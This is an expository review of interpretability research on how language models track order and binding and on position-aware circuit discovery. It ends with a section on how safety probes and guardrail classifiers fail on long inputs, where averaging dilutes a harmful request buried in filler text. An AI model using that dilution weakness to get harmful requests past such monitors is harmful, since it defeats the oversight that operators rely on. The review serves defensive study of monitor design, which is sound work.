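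There is better evidence that GPT-2 carries name and order separately. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, approximated each activation in the circuit as a sum:

activation ≈ average + u(indirect object) + u(subject) + u(order)

Each u is the average activation over all prompts that share one value, such as "Mary" as the indirect object, minus the overall average. To change the order inside the model, the researchers subtracted the vector for one order and added the vector for the other, without changing the name vectors. More than 80% of the time, the model then gave the same answer as it did with activations from a prompt that really had the other order.

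SAEs trained on the same prompts did not find this simple description. In the queries of one name mover head, they split the two possible orders into ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning.

### Order of mention in larger models

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, ran the kind of test that separates ordinal position from its rivals, though in larger models and on a different task. The prompts list facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", and end with a question about one of them. Zhou measured how the hidden state at the last token changes when the question moves from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many lists:

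v = average of [h(question about fact 2) − h(question about fact 1)]

Adding v to a question about the first fact of a new list should make the model answer with the second fact, even though every name and food is different. In lists of four facts, such vectors produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

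Zhou tested what the model counts by using facts with two subjects. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In Qwen, a vector chosen by the order of facts gave the intended answer 65.3% of the time, and one chosen by the order of names never did. Zhou also added filler text so that order and token distance pointed to different facts. Qwen chose the fact with the right order 72 percentage points more often than the one at the right distance. The margin was smaller in Gemma and Llama, and the two-subject vectors worked much less often in Llama.

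Ordinal position can also have more than one coordinate. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) used texts that give several kinds of information about several people or things. The hidden state at each piece of information encoded two numbers, one for the order in which the person or thing it described appeared and one for the order in which that kind of information appeared. Plotted along two directions, the hidden states formed a grid.

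### Three ways to find the answer

These experiments show that models can look things up by ordinal position, but not that they have no other way. To answer a question about "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to keep track of which food goes with which person, a problem known as binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, describe three ways of retrieving the answer:

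- **Positional retrieval.** Asked what Ann loves, the model notes that Ann is in the second pair and takes the food from the second pair.
- **Lexical retrieval.** The model looks for the food that carries the label "Ann". This is possible because "pie" comes after "Ann", so attention can copy the name into the vector at "pie".
- **Reflexive retrieval.** Asked who loves pie, the model can't look for a name labelled "pie", because the causal mask stops "Ann" from attending to a later word. Instead, "Ann" supplies a pointer to itself, which attention copies to "pie". The question picks up the pointer at "pie" and follows it back to "Ann".

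On an ordinary prompt all three give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts in which each mechanism would lead to a different one:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
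| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the second prompt, saved the residual stream vector at its last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the run on the original prompt. If the vector encodes "second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the original prompt. If it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

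The answer "pie" could also mean that the vector already contained the answer. To check this, the researchers changed "pie" in the second prompt to "cod", which doesn't occur in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched at the same layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. So at the earlier layer the vector held a pointer to the answer, and the original prompt had no "cod" for it to point to.

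The main experiments used lists of 20 groups and nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every model did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten. Across these models and tasks, positional retrieval decided the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group, but its share fell to about 20% in the middle. There, lexical retrieval took over when the question asked for the last item in a group, and reflexive retrieval when it asked for the first. The positional signal was still present in the middle but imprecise, since many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one it indicated.

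This U-shape resembles the one that the causal mask and residual connections produce, but it shows which signal determines the answer when the signals conflict, not how much influence each token has. The conflict is also artificial. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both signals indicated. A 20% share therefore doesn't mean that position accounts for a fifth of how the model finds the answer on an ordinary prompt.

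### A model of the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each support exactly one group. N is a bell curve centred on p, so the positional signal also supports neighbouring groups. Its width σ depends on p, and the fitted curve is widest when p is a middle group.

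They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's average probabilities under patching and tested it on held-out combinations of p, l and r. The table shows how similar the predicted probabilities were to the real ones, averaged over questions about each of the three items in a group, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Account of retrieval | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position exact instead of blurred | 0.85 |
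| Blurred position alone | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position alone | 0.44 |

The 95% agreement is for average probabilities, so the formula doesn't necessarily predict 95% of individual answers. The last row shows the account that Gur-Arieh and colleagues challenge, which does worse than spreading the probability evenly. Most of its deficit comes from treating position as exact, since a blurred positional signal alone scores 0.76. The older account was wrong about both how precise the signal is and what else the model uses.

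A list with more groups is also longer in tokens, which could explain the blurring. The researchers therefore padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler sentences until they were as long as lists of 20. The results still depended on the number of groups and hardly changed with length, as expected if the model tracks ordinal position. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, lexical retrieval weakened, and positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

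The balance also depends on the positional encoding. Enouen and Galhotra used the same patching test to compare open models. Of the answers that any of the three mechanisms explained, positional retrieval accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B but only 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. To isolate the cause, they compared small models that differed only in their attention layers. When every layer used global attention with RoPE, a probe could read an item's place in a list of 20 with 94.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 91.6% when half the layers were local, and 82.7% when the remaining global layers also had no positional encoding. Probes for the object attached to each item stayed at about 99% in all three cases, so the loss was specific to ordinal position.

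That difference may also explain why each design does better on different tasks. The model with NoPE in its global layers did far better than the all-RoPE model when it had to return every value stored under one key (80.8% against 35.0%). It did worse when it had to pick one key from four that shared half their words (57.4% against 84.6%), where similar keys easily confuse matching by content.

### Finding and repairing wrong lookups

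When a model returns the wrong item, its hidden state may still contain the right one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 models on lists of eight nouns, each paired with an action word. After 64 random tokens, the prompt repeated one noun, and the model had to supply the paired action word. The pairs were new in every trial, so knowledge from training couldn't help. For each model, the researchers trained a probe to predict the right word from the residual stream at the last token.

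On trials that the model got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time, averaged over the 14 models that made enough errors to measure. Guessing among the eight words in the list would be right 12.5% of the time. When the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn, the probe gave the matching word about half the time on average across the 16 models. This is well above 12.5%, so in most models the probe wasn't relying only on which words were present.

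Disagreement between the probe and the model can therefore be a sign that the model's answer may be wrong. The researchers scored each trial by the probe's confidence, with a minus sign if the probe and the model disagreed. This score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its advantage over the entropy of the model's output was only 0.025 and could be zero. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and computing it doesn't require a probe.

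To repair an error, they pushed the hidden state h away from the model's answer and towards the probe's:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖

Each μ is the average hidden state for one answer, and α sets the strength of the shift. If the probe and the model agree, the researchers leave h unchanged. With α = 0.5 and lists of six pairs, accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4B it rose from 32% to 75%, while in two models that were already accurate it barely changed. Random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The method also made some right answers wrong. Depending on the model, between 64% and 97% of the answers that were originally right stayed right.

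Some of this information may also be visible in the output. A follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), compared probes with decoders that use only the model's scores for the candidate answers. On a sample of errors from late in training, it found no clear sign that the final hidden state contained information missing from those scores.

A simpler repair is to restate the correct pairing close to the question. When *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tried this in one long-distance test, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. The repair requires knowing the correct pairing in advance, but the result shows that the model could use the pairing once it was nearby.

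None of these results shows which retrieval mechanism failed. Ravulapalli and colleagues pooled errors from all eight positions in the list. Sorting the errors by position and checking how often the wrong answer was a neighbour of the right one would show whether a blurred positional signal caused them.

### Why short prompts make position look sufficient

Position-agnostic explanations understate the role of position, but researchers can also overstate it. The idea that models bind items with order labels came from studies of short lists. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models tag the members of a pair with a shared "binding ID", and later work interpreted these tags as places in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the studies in which position alone explained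 the model's behaviour used only two or three groups and asked the model only about the last item in a group. In two 2024 studies that used seven groups, position explained much less.

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, positional retrieval stayed strong at both ends of the list and steadily weakened in between. Tests on short lists had covered almost only the ends, where positional retrieval works best, because a list of two groups has no middle and a list of three has only one middle group.

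Two pairs also allow too few answers. The test with ale, jam, pie and tea has four outcomes, so it needs four foods to tell them apart. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still uses two pairs. It subtracts the average vector for questions about the first pair, adds the average vector for questions about the second, and checks whether the answer flips. A flip shows that order can control the answer. But averaging over many names removes any particular name from the vector, so the test can't measure how much the model also relies on names.

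Zhou's high transfer rates likewise overstate how much the models depend on position when names are available. Zhou moved vectors between lists with entirely different names and foods, where a lexical or reflexive signal would have nothing to match, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models fall back on position in that situation. The experiments still establish what kind of position the models use. Zhou acknowledges that models also use the other mechanisms for long lists. Even in lists of up to eight facts, the vectors worked best for the first fact and less well towards the middle, where the hidden states for neighbouring places are closer together.

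The indirect object prompts have the same weakness, since they offer only two candidate names, one first and one last. On these prompts, the position signal outweighs the token signal by 2.31 to 0.99. With ten names in the sentence, GPT-2 might have to rely much more on the name itself, and a circuit based on the original prompts would then give the wrong balance between the two signals.

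## Does ignoring position produce the wrong circuit?

Most automated searches for circuits give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. *Query Circuits* (2025), for instance, defines a circuit as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers without token positions. Such a search can select the wrong edges, but this does not necessarily give researchers a wrong account of how the model works, because two circuits with different edges can do the same computation.

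### How attribution patching scores an edge

Activation patching with a second prompt needs a separate run of the model for every edge. That is impractical when each token has its own edges, because GPT-2 small then has about 593,000 on an average indirect object prompt and Llama-3-8B has about 26 million. Edge attribution patching, which Aaquib Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of every edge from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

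g = (z*ᵤ − zᵤ)·∇ᵥM

M measures the behaviour, usually as the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. The vectors zᵤ and z*ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and second prompts. The gradient ∇ᵥM gives the rate at which M changes with each coordinate of v's input.

Suppose u's output is (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 1) on the second, and the gradient is (0.5, 3). The score is (−2)(0.5) + (0)(3) = −1, so replacing the original output with the second should lower the logit difference by about 1. M is more sensitive to the second coordinate, but that coordinate is the same in both prompts, so it adds nothing to the score.

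The estimate assumes M changes in a straight line between the two prompts. This fails when the gradient is close to zero, for example because a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A large change in the head's input might then make a difference even though a small one doesn't. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses five points.

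### Two errors from adding up positions

The formula gives a score for an edge at one position. Most researchers then add up the scores over all positions, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* still does. The table shows four made-up edges and three ways of combining their scores.

| Edge | Scores | Sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 and −9 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| B | +2 and +2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
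| C | +8 at one position | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | +1 at each of ten positions | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The ordinary sum ranks A last, behind B, although A has much stronger effects than B. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation. The sum also ranks D first, ahead of C, although D has little effect at any single token, which they call overestimation.

The ordinary sum estimates the effect of replacing the edge's value at every position at once. For A, that effect is almost zero, because the gain at one position offsets the loss at the other. But a circuit should list the parts that affect the output, and A has a large effect at each of these positions.

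To find out how common the two errors are, Haklay and colleagues compared different rankings of the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For cancellation, they compared ranking by ordinary sums within each prompt with ranking by sums of sizes. For overestimation, they compared ranking by sums of sizes with ranking by largest size. The table shows what share of the top edges changed. The controls show how much a ranking changed when only the prompts were different.

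| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the highest-ranked edges therefore depends on how the scores are combined, far more than the choice of prompts explains. However, these figures only count edges that enter or leave the list. They don't measure how much of the model's behaviour those edges account for. The largest score is also only one possible standard for judging an edge's importance. An edge like D could matter a great deal in a task such as counting, which needs a small contribution from every token.

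### Edges between positions

In a position-agnostic graph, every edge joins two components at the same token. Attention moves information between tokens, but it does so inside the head's node. The graph can therefore show that a duplicate token head feeds an S-inhibition head, but not that the information travels from the second "John" at position 9 to the final "to" at position 13.

Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each head a separate node at every position. Three edges connect a head at position 13 to position 9: one carries the value from position 9, another carries the key from position 9, and the third carries the query from position 13 as it is matched with that key. To score an edge, PEAP replaces only the vector that edge carries, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change in the output by the gradient. The softmax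 inside the head is therefore computed exactly, and only the effect on the rest of the model is estimated.

Suppose a name mover head gives "Mary" an attention score of 2 and "John" a score of 0, so they receive 88% and 12% of its attention. Attending fully to "Mary" would raise the logit difference by 1, and attending fully to "John" would lower it by 1, so the head contributes 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If the replacement key at John's position also has an attention score of 2, the attention splits evenly and the contribution falls to zero. The key edge from "John" therefore scores −0.76. A search that scored only same-position edges would miss this edge.

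The method then builds the circuit backwards from the prediction. At each step it looks at the edges leading into nodes already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, the method removes any node with no path back to the input tokens.

### Prompts of different lengths

Averaging position-specific scores over many prompts works only if position 9 means the same thing in each of them. It does in the Greater-Than task, with its single fixed-length template. For other tasks, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, and call the list of labels a schema. Their schema for the indirect object task lines up prompts like these:

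| Span | Short prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | When | After the lunch, |
| Indirect object | Mary | Mary |
| Conjunction | and | and |
| Subject | John | John |
| Next token | went | went |
| First action | to the store, | to the big new store, |
| Subject again | John | John |
| Second action | gave a drink | gave a drink |
| Last token | to | to |

The search sums an edge's scores within each pair of spans, averages the totals over the prompts, and selects a circuit as if every span were a single token. To test the circuit on a real prompt, the researchers expand each selected edge into all the token-level edges between its two spans. A schema identifies tokens by their role in the sentence instead of their index. Scores can still cancel within a long span such as "to the store," but no longer between the two mentions of John.

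Writing schemas by hand takes work and some prior knowledge of the model, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do it. Claude wrote one schema for each of three groups of five prompts, then merged them into one. If the merged schema couldn't validly divide at least 80% of the fifteen prompts, the process started again. Claude then applied the finished schema to every prompt. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't do this reliably enough to be usable.

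A schema based only on grammar can miss distinctions that the model uses. For the Greater-Than task, Claude first put all four digits of the starting year in one span, although the answer depends on the last two. The researchers therefore also marked the tokens whose embeddings most influenced the model's output, as measured by the gradient. With these marks, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human-written schema does.

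The process is less dependable than the final results suggest, because the researchers ran it three times for each task and used the best run. In one case, 48% of the prompts were valid in one run and 92% in another.

### How much smaller are the circuits?

On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of position-agnostic ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction comes from how edges are counted. A position-agnostic circuit keeps an edge at all twelve tokens or at none, so an edge useful at only one token counts twelve times. This difference in counting accounts for at most about one order of magnitude, so the rest must come from better edge selection.

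Haklay and colleagues also tested the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and a gender bias task in Llama-3-8B. They measured how often the circuit predicted the same token as the full model. In every case, position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position. When Claude was given the influence marks, its schemas did about as well as human ones, and slightly better on the indirect object task in Llama. The human schema for that task came from work on GPT-2, so it may not suit the larger model.

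The gender bias task also shows that small circuits can be misleading. In a typical prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to say whom "she" refers to. The right answer is the doctor, but Llama answered with the stereotype on 65% of such prompts, and the researchers studied only those. On these prompts, small circuits often gave the right answer even though the full model did not. The biased answer prevailed only in larger circuits, and this effect was stronger when the search distinguished positions. Someone who studied only a small, readable circuit would therefore have explained how the model works out pronouns but missed its bias.

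The method has two limits. A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt, so the researchers had to treat indirect object prompts with Mary first and those with John first as separate datasets. One schema could cover both only by putting the two names in the same span, which would mix their signals again. The method also has no standard for a good schema beyond whether it leads to a small and faithful circuit.

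Later studies have used the method, but none from 2026 seems to have repeated the direct comparison. The largest application, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), studies why models that grade text give different verdicts when asked for a score from 1 to 5 than when asked for a yes or no. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 position-specific edges in a run on a corrupted prompt recovered nearly all of the model's judgment, while restoring random edges recovered almost none of it. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the method works on models much larger than GPT-2.

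To compare circuits between tasks, however, Feldhus and colleagues dropped the positions again, because tokens in a customer review and a grammar test don't correspond, so position-specific edges would be hard to match. Their main conclusion is that a shared set of components in the middle and later layers forms the judgment, and separate heads near the end turn it into the requested format. They report that ACDC, an automated method that removes edges one at a time and normally ignores position, pointed to the same shared set. This suggests that position matters less for finding the components than for finding where they act, but the two methods differ in other ways too.

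### Different edges, same computation

The selected edges can change without changing the explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues made the best case for this with their 75 circuits for a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word to copy, ten distracting words, and the first five again, after which the model had to supply the sixth word. They varied word frequency across five Pythia models and ran ACDC three times for each combination of model and frequency.

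In every model, two circuits for words of the same frequency shared slightly more edges than two circuits for words of different frequency. To test whether this mattered, the researchers started with the edges that all the frequency groups shared and added the edges found for only one group. If the edges found only for rare words, for example, had a role specific to those words, adding them should mainly improve accuracy on rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the group they came from and by 73 on the others. Across all five models, the gain on other groups was 81% to 97% of the gain on the group they came from.

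Even repeating the search for the same word frequency gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' test prompts as on its own. Many of the edges that varied belonged to heads that attend to the BOS token or spread their attention widely. Most of the heads known to do the copying were in the shared part.

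The researchers also shortened the prompt by removing the ten distracting words, which changed the circuit in Pythia-160M. Only 54% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. The circuit for long prompts still scored 88.9% on short ones, compared with 88.4% for the full model. So for this task, a large change in distance altered the list of edges but left the computation intact.

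These tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six models that used separate components for the two rules, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Haklay and colleagues' controls show that the change in ranking isn't random, but it may still make no difference to the computation. The frequency effect on Pythia's circuits wasn't random either, and it didn't change the computation. Position still needs a similar transfer test. A researcher could start with the edges both searches find, add those that only the position-aware search finds, and check whether the added edges contribute something that the position-agnostic edges can't replace.

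Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits score higher when the test keeps connections that the search didn't choose. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component. Doing so raised the accuracy of the shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections. A position-agnostic circuit similarly keeps each chosen edge at every token, so its high faithfulness may come partly from activity at positions that the explanation doesn't cover.

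### Why two measures of cancellation differ

Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated a separate score for each edge at each token. When they added up the scores, opposite signs cancelled 7–13% of the total. This range can't be compared directly with Haklay and colleagues' 17.1%, which is a share of the places in a ranking rather than a share of all the scores.

Suppose edge A, with its scores of +10 and −9, is one of many edges whose scores have absolute values that sum to 200. Cancellation reduces A's contribution from 19 to 1, which lowers the total by 18, or 9%, and moves A from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. If every edge lost 9% instead, the total would fall by the same amount but the ranking wouldn't change. So 7–13% cancellation could change the ranking a lot or not at all.

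The copying task also leaves less room for cancellation. The corrupted prompt differs from the original only in its last five tokens (positions 17 to 21), and 64–74% of the total score is at position 21, where the model makes its prediction. Haklay and colleagues, by contrast, replaced all three names in the indirect object prompts, so an edge could have a score anywhere from the first name onwards.

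The earlier positions can matter even though they score zero. An induction head can find the word to copy only if a previous-token head has marked it, and that mark is at position 6. The two prompts are identical up to position 16, so replacing the mark with its counterpart from the other prompt changes nothing. The method misses it for the same reason that patching missed the positional encoding in Miller and colleagues' hand-built transformer.

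When two circuits shared an edge, its scores were distributed over the five positions in almost the same way regardless of word frequency. Cosine similarity was 0.981–0.995 within a frequency group and 0.978–0.990 between groups. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny, and the researchers didn't test whether it affects the computation. They leave position-aware searches to future work.

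### When the prompt changes the mechanism

The order of the names in the indirect object task seems to matter, because GPT-2's name mover head responds to different signals for the two orders. Franco and colleagues found these signals by running the model once on each prompt, without a second prompt for comparison. Whenever a head attends from one token to another, they look for a small set of outputs from earlier components whose removal would bring that attention below a threshold. This identifies both the information that makes the head attend there and the components that supply it.

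In GPT-2's circuit for "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head writes a matching signal at the final "to". The name mover head attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, "Justin", so the model can't use this mechanism. Many signals elsewhere in the circuit were similar for the two name orders, but the combined signals that reached the name mover head at "to" had a negative cosine similarity.

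Franco and colleagues found the same division in a multilingual model, mGPT, which they tested in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so swapping two names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence did.

A search that pools both orders would list the name mover head once, with all its incoming edges. Even a complete list could fail to show that the head finds the answer in two ways. Haklay and colleagues require a fixed span order, which prevents this mixing, although they introduced the requirement for a technical reason. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the signals for one order would also work for the other, so the evidence for two mechanisms is good but not conclusive.

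Some newer methods look for what stays the same across prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) combines gradients from several paraphrases of a prompt and ranks heads and MLP projections by the gradient patterns that the paraphrases share. This should filter out effects that depend on one particular wording. But a ranking of whole heads can't show that one head receives different information in two kinds of sentence.

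The published indirect object circuit fails systematically on certain kinds of ordinary input, according to a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite. It also fails on Nainani and colleagues' prompts with a second "Mary", because it is too specific about position and feeds the duplicate token heads only at the second "John". A position-agnostic circuit would probably do better on these prompts because it would keep the same edges at every token, whereas a position-aware search on the original sentences would have produced a circuit with the same flaw.

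### Which errors change the explanation?

Overestimation mainly affects the circuit's size and precision. It adds edges that do little at most tokens, which makes the circuit harder to read and can push out a more important edge if the circuit's size is fixed. The account of the mechanism becomes false only if someone concludes from the extra edges that a head does the same job at every token.

Cancellation is more serious because it can remove a necessary step from the explanation. The damage depends on whether the model has another route. Many edges in the copying task had substitutes, so losing one would leave the explanation intact. But if an edge has no substitute and helps at one token while hurting at another, the model's answer depends on the balance between the two effects, and an explanation without the edge leaves out both.

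The lack of edges between tokens is one of the errors most likely to give a wrong mechanism, more so than errors from summing. The three-step account of the indirect object task depends on where each step happens, and a position-agnostic circuit can contain the right heads in the right order without showing this. Researchers often infer the positions from attention patterns, but a head can attend strongly to a token without that attention affecting the answer.

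The other problem is pooling prompts that the model handles differently, such as the two name orders in GPT-2. Scoring edges by position doesn't solve this unless the researcher also separates the prompts. Researchers can't detect the problem with a single template, just as they couldn't see the other ways models retrieve paired items when they used short lists.

The direct evidence so far shows only that position-agnostic searches select larger and less precise circuits. No published comparison seems to show that position-agnostic and position-aware searches lead researchers to different explanations of the same task. Haklay and colleagues measured the circuits' size and faithfulness but left the roles of the components for later work, and researchers arrived at the position-specific explanation of the indirect object task by tracing the circuit by hand.

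## Do safety claims from interpretability depend on token position?

AI companies have begun to use probes to detect dangerous requests, and many researchers describe refusal as a single direction in a model's hidden states. Each layer has a separate hidden state for every token, so both approaches require researchers to choose which token positions to read and how to combine the hidden states into one answer.

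### How a probe turns many tokens into one score

A linear probe gives the token at position j a score sⱼ = w·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the hidden state and w is a learned vector. Suppose a prompt contains a dangerous request 20 tokens long. Each of those tokens scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the combined score is above 0. The table compares a 100-token prompt with a 10,000-token prompt, each with the request in the middle.

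| Way of combining scores | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.99 |
| Learned attention | 4.0 | −0.77 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Highest mean of any 10 tokens in a row | 5 | 5 |

The mean detects the request in the short prompt but not in the long one, where 9,980 harmless tokens dilute the request's 20. The dilution depends on the request's share of the text, not on its position.

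A learned-attention probe computes an average using softmax weights. In this example, dangerous tokens have an attention score 3 higher than harmless ones, which gives each about 20 times the weight. That is enough to raise an alarm among 100 tokens, but among 10,000 the request gets only 4% of the total weight. To raise an alarm at that length, the probe would have to give each dangerous token about 100 times the weight of a harmless one.

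Using the maximum token score has the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each benign token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 0, a 100-token prompt causes a false alarm about 1% of the time and a 10,000-token prompt 63% of the time. Averaging over short windows is a compromise. One stray token with a score of 5 raises its window's mean only to −0.4, so an alarm requires at least two such tokens in the same window.

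Reading only the last token works if the model's attention heads have already moved the relevant information there, but the example assumes they haven't. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports that ordinary typos can also make probes less reliable by disturbing nearby hidden states, even when the meaning stays the same.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested these choices on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read its middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. The long test prompts surrounded a request with code from public repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

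The researchers compared several designs. The moving-average probe updates a running score at each token,

mⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5mⱼ₋₁

and reports the highest value it reaches. The three most recent tokens carry 87.5% of the weight, so this is close to a plain maximum. A MultiMax probe has several heads, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up the results. The probe that the researchers selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and reports the highest.

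| Classifier | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
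| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

As in the worked example, the mean and attention probes miss most attacks in long prompts, while the designs based on a maximum find nearly all of them but raise more false alarms. A MultiMax variant with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed 88% of attacks, which contradicts their statement that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs.

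The best explanation for the missed attacks is that averaging over a long prompt diluted the signal from the request. A less likely explanation is that hidden states deep in a long text differ from those the probe was trained on, as happens with some SAEs beyond their training length. The selected probe had never trained on long prompts either, yet it missed only 3% of attacks, so the tokens of the request must still have scored highly. It is unclear whether the request's place in the prompt also mattered, because the error rates combine requests placed before, after and within the code.

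Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An automated search through about 2,500 designs independently found one similar to MultiMax. The selected probe scored 2.64% on an overall error measure that penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much. Sending only the probe's uncertain cases to Flash, about 8% of the total, gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error are wide.

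Google has since deployed probes that detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this deployment, but the selected probe may not be the one in use.

### Safety classifiers on long inputs

Many developers also run a guardrail, a separate language model that reads a prompt or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails in *LongGuard*, counting one model's strict and loose settings separately. They placed a short harmful or harmless passage in Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The table shows the share of harmful passages that each of five guardrails caught.

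| Guardrail | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Across all 15 guardrails, the share of harmful passages caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while accuracy on harmless passages fell by only 1.3 points. Some errors were malfunctions rather than misjudgments. At the longest length, for instance, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were not valid labels, and the researchers counted these as wrong. The decline was slightly less steady than Chen and colleagues describe, since three guardrails recovered slightly between 16,384 and 32,768 words.

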